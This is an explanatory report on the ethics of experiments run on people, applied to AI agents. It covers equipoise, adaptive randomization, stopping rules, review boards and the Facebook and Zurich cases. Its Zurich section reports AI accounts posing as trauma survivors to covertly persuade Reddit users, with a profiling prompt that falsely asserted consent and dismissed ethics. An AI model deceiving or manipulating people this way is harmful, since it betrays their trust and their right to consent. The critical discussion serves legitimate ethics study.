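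The second condition affects the size of the test. Two successes in a two-person test would change the assistant's recommendation, but would raise the seven skeptics' credence only to 0.41, so the skeptics would still prefer the known option. A 100-person test would almost certainly lead all ten experts to agree. An agent that considers only the value of information to itself can therefore choose a test too small to convince others.

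London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, make the first condition more precise by placing each expert on a scale of confidence from 0% to 100%. At least a "reasonable minority" must fall on each side of 50%. They argue that the best time for a trial is often when most experts mildly prefer the standard treatment and a few strongly prefer a new one. If researchers wait until opinion is evenly split, the two camps may have become too committed to accept the result. When a well-run trial found in 1970 that the diabetes drug tolbutamide was ineffective and possibly harmful, many doctors were unpersuaded. London and colleagues do not say how large a reasonable minority must be, for example whether three experts out of ten are enough.

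### Objections and alternatives

The philosopher Fred Gifford argues that clinical equipoise is ambiguous, because it is unclear who belongs to the community and whether equipoise ends when most members agree or only when the last dissenter does. He also notes that a doctor choosing for one patient today needs less evidence than a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug, so equipoise may end before the trial has produced enough evidence for the regulator. If all ten experts in the example had a credence of 0.5, a single success would make them all prefer the new option, but none would consider the matter proved.

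London and colleagues reply that skeptics usually need more evidence than enthusiasts, so disagreement lasts longer than Gifford supposes. Doubts about rare side effects can also persist after a drug has clearly worked. This answers him well when experts have different reasons for their views, but not when they all think alike.

The philosopher Scott Gelfand has also argued that Freedman's requirement is ambiguous and that its best interpretation forbids too many trials, the same objection Freedman raised to theoretical equipoise. In *A partial defense of clinical equipoise* (2019), Gelfand nonetheless defends a slightly modified version of the requirement.

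Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject the idea that researchers owe their subjects what doctors owe their patients. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), they call for abandoning clinical equipoise because research and treatment have fundamentally different ethics. In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), they observe that no good doctor would choose a patient's drug by tossing a coin and then avoid finding out which drug it was, so if researchers may do this, they cannot have the same duties as doctors.

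Miller and Brody also separate two ideas that clinical equipoise combines: that a trial needs an open question worth answering, and that nobody should receive a treatment known to be inferior. A trial comparing a new antidepressant with a placebo can satisfy the first but violate the second, since effective antidepressants already exist. They would allow some such trials as long as researchers do not exploit the participants, which requires a valuable question, sound methods, fair selection, informed consent and risks that are not excessive. A study's value to society cannot excuse a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable.

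Miller and David Wendler turned part of this approach into the net risks test. Reviewers compare each procedure in a study with the best alternative available to the participant. If the procedure is worse, the difference is a net risk. The reviewers then ask whether that risk is small enough and whether the knowledge gained justifies it, and they repeat the check for the study as a whole. In the running example, the net risk is an 8-point lower chance of success per person. That may be acceptable if failure means a dull article, but not if it means an untreated infection.

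The net risks test is the easiest of these standards to program because it works directly with the agent's own estimates. But *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) objects that, among other failings, the test provides no ethical standards for evaluating risks and benefits consistently. This is a serious problem for an agent with a long horizon. If the agent may weigh 8 lost successes against 60,000 later ones, it can justify almost any risk to a small group. The limit on what each person may lose has to be fixed separately, so that it does not rise with the number of later users.

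London keeps the requirement of expert disagreement but justifies it differently. He argues that all researchers, not only doctors, must respect participants as free and equal people. Otherwise, the same experiment could be acceptable when an economist runs it and unacceptable when a physician does. He distinguishes people's personal interests, which depend on their particular plans, from their basic interests in the abilities and freedoms they need to make and pursue any plan. Risks to either kind of interest must be no greater than the research requires. If illness or injury threatens someone's basic interests, that person must also receive care that at least a reasonable minority of experts consider the best available.

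This seems the most useful account for an AI agent, because it sets a firm limit where the stakes are high without requiring expert disagreement for every minor test. Clinical equipoise also still matters in practice. *Clinical equipoise* (2024) calls it the de facto gold standard for randomized trials, even though its shortcomings are widely known. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* reports that concerns centered on equipoise halted a hepatitis B vaccine trial that the US health department had planned in Guinea-Bissau.

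### Applying equipoise to an AI agent

Freedman, London and their critics wrote about human researchers, so the applications to AI agents below are this report's inferences from their arguments.

A medical assistant can draw on the opinions of doctors, and a tutor on those of teachers, but there may be no one with an evidence-based opinion about a new style of chatbot reminder. In *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, Hey, London and colleagues (2017) count a lack of evidence that either option is inferior as a form of equipoise. Taken alone, that would let an agent test anything nobody has studied. But they also suggest that when experts know too little to form a view, laboratory work or small early studies may be a better first step than a randomized trial. An agent in that position should similarly begin with existing records and simulations, then perhaps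 a few volunteers. It also shouldn't choose its own experts, since it could probably find someone to support almost any test.

Copies of one model are poor substitutes for a community of experts. Suppose someone asks 100 copies of the assistant which option is better, and each answers at random in proportion to its credence. About 30 will name the new option. All 100 copies have the same evidence and expect the new option to succeed for 52% of people, so their answers differ only by chance, even though the 30 look like a reasonable minority.

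Different models trained on similar data have a milder version of this problem. If n judges are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average estimate is about as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 models are worth about two independent judges. Disagreement among models could still be useful if it leads people to evidence that some of the models had missed. Until then, it is safer to count similar models as one voice.

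An agent may also know more than the experts. Suppose the three enthusiasts support the new option only because they have not seen the assistant's private records, which would persuade them to prefer the known option. Freedman's treatment of interim results suggests that this disagreement should not count. He holds that clinical equipoise ends when those who know the results believe that no open-minded clinician who saw them would still favor the other treatment. The agent's operators should therefore show the experts the records before relying on their disagreement.

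An agent may make accurate predictions that it cannot explain. Freedman gave no moral weight to a doctor's hunch, however strong, but a long record of correct predictions is evidence that experts can examine. If they find it convincing, it can end their disagreement. Until they have examined it, the agent's confidence in a treatment that no expert supports does not justify a trial.

One of Freedman's arguments applies poorly to a widely used assistant. When doctors disagree, some patients will receive the new treatment even without a trial. But if everyone uses the same assistant, and it always recommends the known option, nobody will receive the new one without a test. Participants assigned the new option therefore give up the known one, which they would otherwise have received. The test may still meet London's standard, because a reasonable minority of experts consider the new option best,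 but the operators cannot tell participants that they give up nothing by taking part.

Many tests compare products that nobody has a duty to optimize for the user, so an argument based on a doctor's duty does not apply to them. A news site, for example, doesn't owe its readers the best possible headline. On London's account, the site must still avoid unnecessary risks, but it can test headlines even if experts don't disagree about which is better. Advice about an infection would need expert support even if a company sells it as a product. Tutoring falls between these cases, since one weak explanation does little harm but a year of poor teaching could limit what a student can later do. A company that promises to recommend whatever is best for each user also takes on a duty to do so.

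### What equipoise leaves out

Even when experts disagree, a patient may have a clear preference. *The ethics of clinical trials* (Nardini, 2014) gives the example of a choice between invasive surgery and pills. Valid consent must be voluntary and come from a competent, adequately informed person. Many participants believe that a trial is meant to find the best treatment for them personally, a mistake known as the therapeutic misconception. Users of an AI assistant could easily make the same mistake if its experimental recommendations look just like its ordinary advice.

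Freedman thought that doctors with a clear preference, based on more than a hunch, might be obliged to disclose it and explain that other experts disagree. By the same reasoning, the assistant should tell potential participants that it expects a 52% chance of success with the new option and 60% with the known one. Some may still volunteer, to help others or because they trust the three enthusiasts.

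Equipoise also cannot justify burdens that offer the participant no benefit. London notes that trials often include tests done purely for research, and no expert is unsure whether these help the patient. Some defenders of clinical equipoise apply it only to the treatments and weigh the risks of the other procedures against the value of the knowledge gained. Miller and Brody object that this can produce arbitrary results. It could allow a brain scan study to leave people with depression untreated for six weeks, but forbid a trial of a depression drug from leaving its placebo group untreated for the same period.

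Most of the ways an AI agent gathers information are more like the brain scan than the drug. A tutor that asks a question only to detect guessing isn't choosing between two ways to help the student, so expert disagreement is irrelevant. The tutor's operators have to show that the burden is small and the answer is worth having.

People outside the test need separate protection, because equipoise concerns only the people who receive the options being compared. Suppose a health assistant tests whether to collect a patient's family history by asking the patient or by messaging the patient's relatives. Experts may disagree about which method leads to a better diagnosis, and the patient may agree to either. But the messages could reveal to the relatives both the patient's illness and a risk to their own health that they did not want to know about.

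## Should people be steered to the better option while the test is still running?

Expert disagreement can justify starting a test, but early results may favor one option long before they settle the question. In a conventional trial, about half of the new participants still receive the option that seems worse. Response-adaptive randomization uses the results so far to adjust the odds of assignment, so that more people receive the option that seems better. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the 1933 paper that introduced Thompson sampling.

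### How the odds change

The randomized play-the-winner rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each patient, the researchers draw a ball at random, give the patient that treatment and put the ball back. If the patient does well, they add a ball for the same treatment. Otherwise they add a ball for the other treatment. Suppose the first patient receives treatment A and recovers. The urn now holds two A balls and one B ball, so the second patient has a 2 in 3 chance of receiving A. If that patient receives B and dies, the third patient's chance of receiving A rises to 3 in 4.

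This rule steers people gently. In the running example, suppose the new option succeeds for 80% of people and the known one for 60%. The split then settles where both options produce the same number of failures, with two-thirds of people receiving the new option. The other third continue to receive the worse one, however long the test lasts.

Thompson sampling steers harder. A first success raises the assistant's probability of choosing the new option from 0.3 to about 0.46, and three successes in a row would raise it to 0.77. A first failure lowers it to 0.125, and two failures in a row would lower it to 1 in 22, so the assistant would then serve an average of 22 more people before one of them got the new option. Even if the new option is better, there is a 4% chance that its first two trials fail, so strong steering can delay the discovery that it is better.

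### Eleven babies and one control

The most influential test of the urn method involved newborns with severe persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition that deprives the blood of oxygen. Doctors believed that it killed at least 80% of babies treated conventionally, with ventilators. The alternative was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine draws blood from the body, adds oxygen and returns it. By 1985, several hospitals had reported that at least 80% of babies survived with ECMO, but none had compared these babies with similar ones treated conventionally at the same time.

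Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan set out to make that comparison. According to Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, they had ethical qualms about withholding ECMO from any baby but felt they needed some randomization to convince other doctors. They chose the urn method and planned to enroll ten babies. Ware (1989) reports in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that the first baby received ECMO and survived, and the second received conventional treatment and died. The next eight all received ECMO and survived, as did two more whom the team treated after reaching its target.

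The method made such a lopsided trial likely. If ECMO saved every baby and conventional treatment saved none, the urn would assign an average of only two babies in ten to conventional treatment, with a 36% chance of assigning one or none.

Many doctors were not persuaded. The only baby in the control group was also the sickest in the study. The Michigan team estimated that at most 20% of such babies would survive without ECMO but published no records to support that figure, and another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies had survived with a modified form of ventilation. The team had planned to recommend whichever treatment had the higher survival rate. That plan gave the team at least a 95% chance of choosing correctly if the survival rates differed by 40 percentage points, but a new treatment no better than the old one would still be recommended half the time. The trial showed that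 babies could do well with ECMO but gave very little evidence of how they would have done without it.

### The Harvard trial

Ware, a Harvard biostatistician, designed a second trial with doctors at two Boston hospitals. The hospitals' records showed that 11 of 13 babies with severe disease had died in 1982 and 1983. To limit deaths, the team planned to randomize babies in balanced blocks of four until either group had four deaths, then give every later baby the other group's treatment.

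The trial began in February 1986. Of the first 19 babies, four of the ten on conventional treatment died, and all nine on ECMO survived. The team then stopped randomizing and gave ECMO to 20 more babies, of whom 19 survived. Ware calculated that someone who began with no preference between the treatments would, after the first 19 results, assign a 1% probability to ECMO being worse.

Six of the ten babies in the control group survived, compared with two of 13 in the hospitals' records from earlier years. Ware acknowledged that the team had searched the records for a group with high mortality, which tends to exaggerate the danger. ECMO still looked better, but comparing it with those records alone would have overstated its advantage.

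Berry (1989), in *Comment*, argued that the trial should never have taken place. He thought the Michigan results and other data already showed that ECMO was beneficial, and he pointed out that the Harvard team itself expected more deaths with conventional treatment. He believed doctors should not give a treatment they think is bad just because they are a little uncertain or a minority disagrees. He would have told parents everything and let them choose, even if that weakened the comparison. The statistician Richard Royall added that Ware's method gave similar probabilities when applied to the Michigan babies alone.

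In *Rejoinder*, Ware (1989) replied that his team had not been convinced. ECMO was highly invasive, doctors feared that it could cause brain hemorrhages, and the Michigan trial provided little evidence for deciding how to treat hundreds or thousands of future babies. Other experts wanted even more evidence. After the team had given ECMO to ten babies without randomizing, four outside colleagues advised the team to resume randomization, but it declined. This disagreement supports Ware's claim that the question was open, although Berry would say that the question was not open enough to justify the expected deaths.

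Berry's objection to the consent procedure is harder to answer. The team sought consent only from parents whose babies would receive ECMO and did not tell the other parents about the trial. Ware replied that the hospitals did not offer ECMO outside the trial, so telling those parents would have added to their distress without helping them. But one eligible baby whom the team could not enroll received ECMO at another hospital and survived. Parents who knew about the treatment might have asked about a transfer.

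### What participants gain

The main argument for steering is that fewer participants receive the worse treatment. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, illustrates this with two treatments whose success rates are each equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Any method that ignores the results succeeds for 50% of patients on average. The best adaptive method succeeds for 55.6% if there are four patients and 64.9% if there are 100. Knowing the better treatment from the start would give 66.7%. Berry believes that treating a trial participant well matters as much as treating a later patient well, and that researchers who avoid looking at results to escape an ethical dilemma are acting unethically.

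Robertson and colleagues compared several methods in simulated trials of 200 patients, in which one treatment succeeded 25% of the time and the other 35%:

| Method | Average number of successes | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients than the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 60 | 0% |
| A separate coin toss for each patient | 60 | 7% |
| Randomized play-the-winner | 61 | 1% |
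| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 70 | 0% |

Thompson sampling achieved half of the possible gain but sometimes steered many patients to the worse treatment. With 654 patients, it averaged 220 successes, compared with 196 for equal groups, and the chance of misdirecting a similarly large share of patients fell to 4%. Steering therefore helps most when the trial is large or the difference between treatments is easy to detect.

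### What the comparison loses

Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman objected in 2015 that unequal groups make a trial less efficient. Researchers must either accept a less reliable comparison or enroll more people, which costs more and exposes more people to a new treatment and to research procedures. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, adds that when a trial is larger, more participants can receive the worse treatment even if they are a smaller share of the total.

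Assigning more people to the treatment that looks better can increase the number who receive the worse one, because an unequal split needs more participants for the same precision. If outcomes vary equally under both treatments, a trial with a 9:1 split needs 278 participants to be as precise as one with two groups of 50. In the 9:1 trial, 28 people receive the worse treatment if the split favors the better one, but 250 do if it favors the wrong one. Once the chance of favoring the wrong treatment exceeds about 1 in 10, the expected number receiving the worse treatment is higher than the 50 in a trial with equal groups.

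Robertson and colleagues point out, however, that equal groups are not always the most efficient. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, the most precise comparison assigns people to each option in proportion to √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the option's success rate. With success rates of 60% and 80%, this puts 55% of people on the worse option. Assigning people in proportion to √p instead minimizes failures for a given level of precision, and puts 54% on the better option. Such designs can preserve a trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, but they steer people only slightly. In the simulation above, they produced about one extra success per 200 patients.

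Steering also biases the estimated success rates. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a rule tries it a second time only if the first trial succeeds. Half the time, the first trial fails and the recorded success rate is 0%. Otherwise, the recorded rate averages 75%, because the second trial is equally likely to succeed or fail. The overall average is 37.5%, which is below the true rate of 50%. An unlucky start stays in the record because nobody collects the later results that would dilute it. Robertson and colleagues report that this bias tends to be small for play-the-winner rules and larger for methods that steer strongly, and that statisticians have developed ways to correct it.

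Changes over time can be more misleading. If later patients are healthier and most of them receive whichever treatment did better early on, that treatment will look effective partly because its patients were healthier. In simulated trials of 100 patients with two equally good treatments, one method that steered strongly found a false difference about 5% of the time when conditions were stable, but almost 25% of the time when the success rate of both treatments rose by 24 percentage points during the trial. With a design that steered only slightly, the rate of false differences stayed close to 5%.

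Researchers can guard against such errors by rerunning the assignment rule thousands of times while keeping each patient's recorded outcome fixed. This shows how often the rule would produce an equally large difference if the treatments had no effect. The method works even when nobody knows what changed, but it can miss real differences that a standard test would detect. Robertson and colleagues stress that only large changes caused serious errors in these simulations. Developers of an AI service cannot assume that changes will be small, since they may replace the underlying model or attract a new group of users during the test.

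### Early and late participants

Sim doubts that steering respects each participant's welfare, even if it helps participants on average. The first people to enroll get almost no benefit from it because there are no results yet to guide their treatment. Some later participants receive a treatment despite strong evidence against it. People could try to wait for better odds, but someone has to go first, and the sickest patients often cannot wait.

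One reply is that tomorrow's patients always benefit from what doctors learn today. Sim answers that nobody chooses when a patient falls ill, but researchers choose how a trial distributes its benefits and burdens. That is a fair reason to demand a justification, but it does not make equal groups fairer, because the last participant in a conventional trial still has a 50% chance of receiving the treatment that looks worse in the data so far.

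In a stronger challenge, Sim asks why researchers with enough evidence to change the odds do not stop the trial. Royall argued that a doctor who owes each patient the best care cannot respond to evidence for a treatment merely by making patients more likely to receive it. London avoids this problem by treating the odds as a model of expert opinion. As evidence accumulates, more experts prefer one treatment, so a patient who saw a randomly chosen doctor would be more likely to receive it. But as long as some well-informed experts still recommend the other treatment, giving it to a participant remains acceptable. Sim concedes that this view removes many of the difficulties.

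Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, argues that while experts still have good reason to disagree about which option is better, there is no basis for telling people that they are better off in one group than the other. He thinks researchers should therefore present adaptive trials as a benefit to the research system, not to those who enroll. This goes a little too far, because assigning people based on early results can improve their prospects before those results settle the matter for experts. But it is a sensible warning against using the changing odds of assignment to recruit people.

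Changing the odds also makes consent harder. Participants have to understand that the results are provisional, that they may still receive the treatment currently doing worse, and that the odds depend on other people's outcomes, not their own medical needs. Sim argues that if new results are important enough to change the odds, researchers should tell both new and existing participants about them. But people who learn they are in the disfavored group may drop out, which would make the comparison less reliable. An AI assistant could easily update its notices, but it would face the same problem, since those updates could lead people to leave the test.

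### The dispute in 2026

In an August 2026 exchange in the journal *Clinical Trials*, Baas, Pin and colleagues urged researchers to stop automatically treating equal, unchanging groups as the gold standard (*Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*). They proposed judging each design by the value of the knowledge it produces, the avoidable harm to participants and its use of scarce resources. They call a design adaptive only if researchers specify in advance how it will respond to the data and how they will analyze the results.

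The statistician Colin Begg responded that response-adaptive randomization is "explicitly unethical". In *Rejoinder*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) replied that his objection assumes equipoise requires expert opinion to be evenly divided. If 40% of experts prefer a treatment, those experts may ethically give it to all their own patients, so it cannot be wrong to give a trial participant some chance of receiving it.

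This is a good answer to the objection that unequal odds are wrong in themselves, but an algorithm can keep assigning an option after no expert still prefers it. In the running example, three of the ten experts initially prefer the new option, with a credence of 0.65 in its higher possible success rate. If the first trial fails, their credence falls to 0.38, and all ten experts prefer the known option. Thompson sampling would still give the next person the new option with probability 0.125. Real experts would probably not all change their minds after one failure, but the example shows that a test needs a separate check on whether informed people still disagree.

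### Rules fixed in advance

A stopping boundary specifies how strong the evidence must become before researchers end a trial. Without one, they could keep checking the results until chance produced an impressive difference. If two treatments are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level wrongly shows a difference 5% of the time. Running that test at five evenly spaced points in the trial raises the chance of at least one false finding to about 14%. To correct for this, a boundary requires stronger evidence at each check than a single test would.

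Ware describes how this could have worked with pairs of babies, one on each treatment. Only pairs in which one baby lived and the other died would count. Under one plan, the trial would have stopped if the first six such pairs all favored ECMO, or if ten of the first eleven did. If the treatments were equally good, the chance of the first six pairs all favoring ECMO would be 1 in 64.

The Harvard team's limit of four deaths was easy to follow but less reliable. Berry pointed out that it could have ended randomization after four of six babies had died on conventional treatment and three of four on ECMO. Every later baby would then have received ECMO, even though ECMO's survival rate was lower at that point. A better limit would have depended on the difference between the groups, not just the number of deaths in one.

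Stopping a test early leaves less data and can exaggerate the benefit of a treatment that was doing unusually well at the time. But Baas and colleagues argue that setting the stopping boundary beforehand lets researchers plan for these problems and makes them less likely to stop too late, after participants have suffered avoidable harm.

No boundary can cover every situation, so many trials also have a data monitoring committee, an independent group that sees the interim results and can recommend stopping. The people who recruit and treat patients don't see these results, because knowing which treatment is ahead could influence whom they enroll. In an adaptive trial, the committee also checks that the algorithm is working as planned. Baas and colleagues warn that the committee should not override the algorithm without a clear safety reason, because unplanned changes can make the results impossible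 to interpret. The Harvard team had no such committee. Ware at first thought a small trial did not need one, but later wrote that an external group might have provided valuable input.

### Tests that never end

A continuously learning AI system can easily keep some of these safeguards. Its assignment rule is already in its code, and it can record the probability of each choice, as Agarwal and colleagues' Decision Service does. With those records, researchers can correct for bias and rerun the assignments as a check against changes over time.

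Such a system may have no end point. Thompson sampling never reduces an option's probability to exactly zero, so a service with millions of users could keep giving some of them an option that every expert has rejected. Its operators could add a boundary at which the test stops. In the running example, they might drop the new option once the assistant's credence in the higher success rate fell below 1%, and adopt it for everyone once that credence rose above 99%. Four failures in a row would be enough to drop it, and eight successes in a row to adopt it. On average, fewer than 20 people would try the new option before the test ended, compared with 100 in the original plan. This assumes that the success rate is either 80% or 40%, and a real test with more possibilities would usually need more people.

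The boundary also needs to use the right outcome. Hey notes that adapting a trial helps only if early results arrive quickly and reliably predict the final ones. A tutor can see within seconds whether a student answers the next question correctly, but it may take months to learn whether the student understands the subject. If the tutor steers students toward whatever produces quick correct answers, it may favor hints that give too much away. Its operators could use the quick results to set the odds, and wait for the slower ones before adopting a strategy.

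When one system assigns the options, analyzes the results and decides when to stop, nobody does the job of a monitoring committee. A second program could check its calculations for errors, but people outside the product team should also see the interim results and have the power to halt the test. They would need to look for harms the system does not measure, such as students becoming anxious or giving up.

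When a service's users and options keep changing, an option that failed last year might work now, so a permanent end point to testing may not suit it. Developers can instead run a series of separate tests, each with a fixed set of options, its own boundary and a new explanation of why the question is open. Between tests, everyone would receive the option that had done best.

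## Who should review an experiment that an AI system wants to run?

A monitoring committee can halt a test that is going badly, but somebody has to decide whether the test should start. Investigators should not decide this alone, because they usually want the answer more than their subjects do. The American system of independent review grew out of scandals, above all the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for four decades and withheld treatment. A national commission responded with the Belmont Report (1979), which bases research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. These principles require researchers to seek informed consent, ensure that the expected benefits justify the risks, and avoid choosing subjects just because they are poor, sick or easy to control.

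### What a review board checks

The Common Rule turns these principles into a procedure. Its current text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it.

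Before approving a study, the board must find that the design avoids unnecessary risk. The remaining risks must be reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge sought. The board also checks that subjects are selected fairly and that investigators have adequate plans for consent, safety monitoring and privacy.

For the 100-person test in the running example, the board would have to decide whether the answer is worth lowering each subject's chance of success by 8 points. It would also ask why the investigators chose those 100 people. The consent form would have to describe the known option, because subjects must hear about alternatives that might be better for them. Subjects must also learn the study's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and that they can refuse or leave without penalty.

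A board can waive consent only if all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- It could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Subjects will receive more information afterward, whenever appropriate.

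Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A study that exceeds this limit needs consent, no matter how valuable its results would be. An agent with a horizon of a million people therefore has no more permission to experiment in secret than an agent with a horizon of ten.

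Under the rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research. A board reviewing a study of how AI can change people's opinions would therefore not weigh the danger that propagandists might use the results.

### Why most company tests need no approval

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so it usually doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, but no comparable rules cover experiments on ordinary online products.

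The activity must also be research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two sign-up pages only to choose one for its own product is not doing research under this definition, but it would be if it ran the same comparison to publish a finding about human behavior. Whether a test counts as research depends on its purpose, although the people in it face the same risk either way.

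Some federally funded research is exempt as well. One exemption covers comparisons of teaching techniques in ordinary educational settings that are unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn. An American version of the tutoring experiment by Chang and colleagues might qualify. Another exemption covers brief, harmless behavioral experiments on adults who agree beforehand to take part. Researchers may deceive these participants only if they have also agreed to be deceived.

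Even academic studies of online communities rarely mention ethics review. In a 2021 analysis of studies using Reddit data, only 13.9% mentioned a term such as "institutional review board", according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* Linnet Taylor argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* that regulators should update the definition of experimentation to include data-driven testing, because these tests no longer affect only a single, visible group of people.

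### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread through written posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word, then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the feed was viewed. For two control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random.

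When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in 1,000, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When users saw fewer negative posts, their share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and their share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. These differences are tiny, and word counts measure what people write more directly than how they feel. The paper argued that, on a network of Facebook's size, even such small effects would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. By the same reasoning, a small harm would also matter at that scale.

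Nobody asked the users for consent to the experiment. The paper counted their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent, although the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Hancock worked at Cornell University, whose IRB decided that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and he saw only the results. Facebook, a private company, had no legal duty to follow the Common Rule. The experiment therefore went ahead without review by any university board, and the study was published in a leading scientific journal.

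After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent and the right to opt out. Kramer apologized and wrote that the benefits of the research might not have justified all the anxiety. In October 2014, Facebook announced an internal review process for research on sensitive subjects.

Michelle Meyer and other ethicists warned in *Nature* that the reaction could drive such experiments underground. Because the public dislikes A/B tests, a company that publishes its results risks a scandal that a more secretive competitor avoids. This is a good reason to base review on what a test does to people, whether or not anyone plans to publish the results.

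### Zurich's AI commenters

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly joined these debates using accounts that posted AI-written comments. They wrote in their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that they ran the study because malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

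The researchers compared generic comments, comments in the forum's own style, and comments personalized to the person who had posted. For the personalized comments, a second AI system guessed that person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas. Personalized comments succeeded 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human users. Those rates must leave out many of the AI comments, because 137 deltas is less than 8% of 1,783. The small gap between personalized and generic comments suggests that profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added little.

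Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the profiling system falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice was not binding. The researchers did not tell participants, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The moderators also accused them of adding personalization without a new ethics review.

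The researchers told the moderators about the study only after collecting the data. They apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the question was important enough to justify it, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal and at first declined to oppose publication. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the ethics committee said it would adopt stricter reviews and consult online communities before future experiments.

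The university's claim of minimal risk is hard to accept. Although people meet liars online every day, the bioethicist Samia Hurst points out in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, as they would need a school's permission to study its pupils, and to debrief people and let them withdraw their data.

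The argument that consent was impracticable is stronger. People who know they are debating an AI may respond differently. The moderators suggested working from a downloaded copy of the forum, as OpenAI had done, but that cannot show how unsuspecting people react. Still, the difficulty of getting consent does not excuse the failure to ask the moderators. They would probably have refused, and that was a reason to look for another forum or method.

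Some of the harm fell on people who never spoke to the bots. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Those questions would have remained even if everyone in the debates had consented, so review also has to include someone who can represent the community.

### Do review boards work?

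Researchers complain that IRBs are slow, inconsistent and more concerned with forms than with safety. *Impact of institutional review board practice variation on observational health services research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) supports all three complaints. The investigators needed approval for a single observational study at 43 clinics for American veterans. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. About three-quarters of the sites demanded at least one resubmission, mostly to change the wording of consent forms, but only 12% required a change of substance.

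The government has since addressed some of this. The current Common Rule requires most American studies with several sites to use a single IRB, and it doesn't require yearly renewal for many low-risk studies. Some disagreement between boards is also reasonable, because people differ about how much risk is acceptable.

It is harder to establish whether boards protect anyone. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American IRBs and found plenty of evidence of inconsistency and inefficiency, but no study that measured effectiveness. The main benefit may be invisible, since researchers who expect a review may never propose their worst ideas. The Zurich case offers some evidence in the boards' favor, because the committee identified both of the main complaints before they caused the scandal, although it had no power to make the researchers address them.

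### Learning during ordinary care

Another criticism is that the line between research and practice subjects the wrong activities to review. More than 100 intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist of known precautions for inserting catheters, and bloodstream infections fell by up to 66%. In 2007, the federal office that enforces the Common Rule found that the project counted as research and should have had fuller ethics review, and the hospitals stopped collecting data for a time. They could have used the same checklist without any review if they had not tried to find out whether it worked.

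Peter Pronovost, who led the Michigan project, co-wrote *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* with Faden, Kass and others (2013), about a system in which hospitals continually learn from the care they give. The framework would replace the sharp line between research and treatment with obligations that apply to both, including duties to give each patient the best care and to avoid burdens that have no clinical purpose. Patients would have a duty to contribute to learning, because they benefit from what hospitals learned from others. Faden, Beauchamp and Kass argued in 2014 that, under such a framework, some low-risk randomized comparisons of common treatments could go ahead with simplified consent or none.

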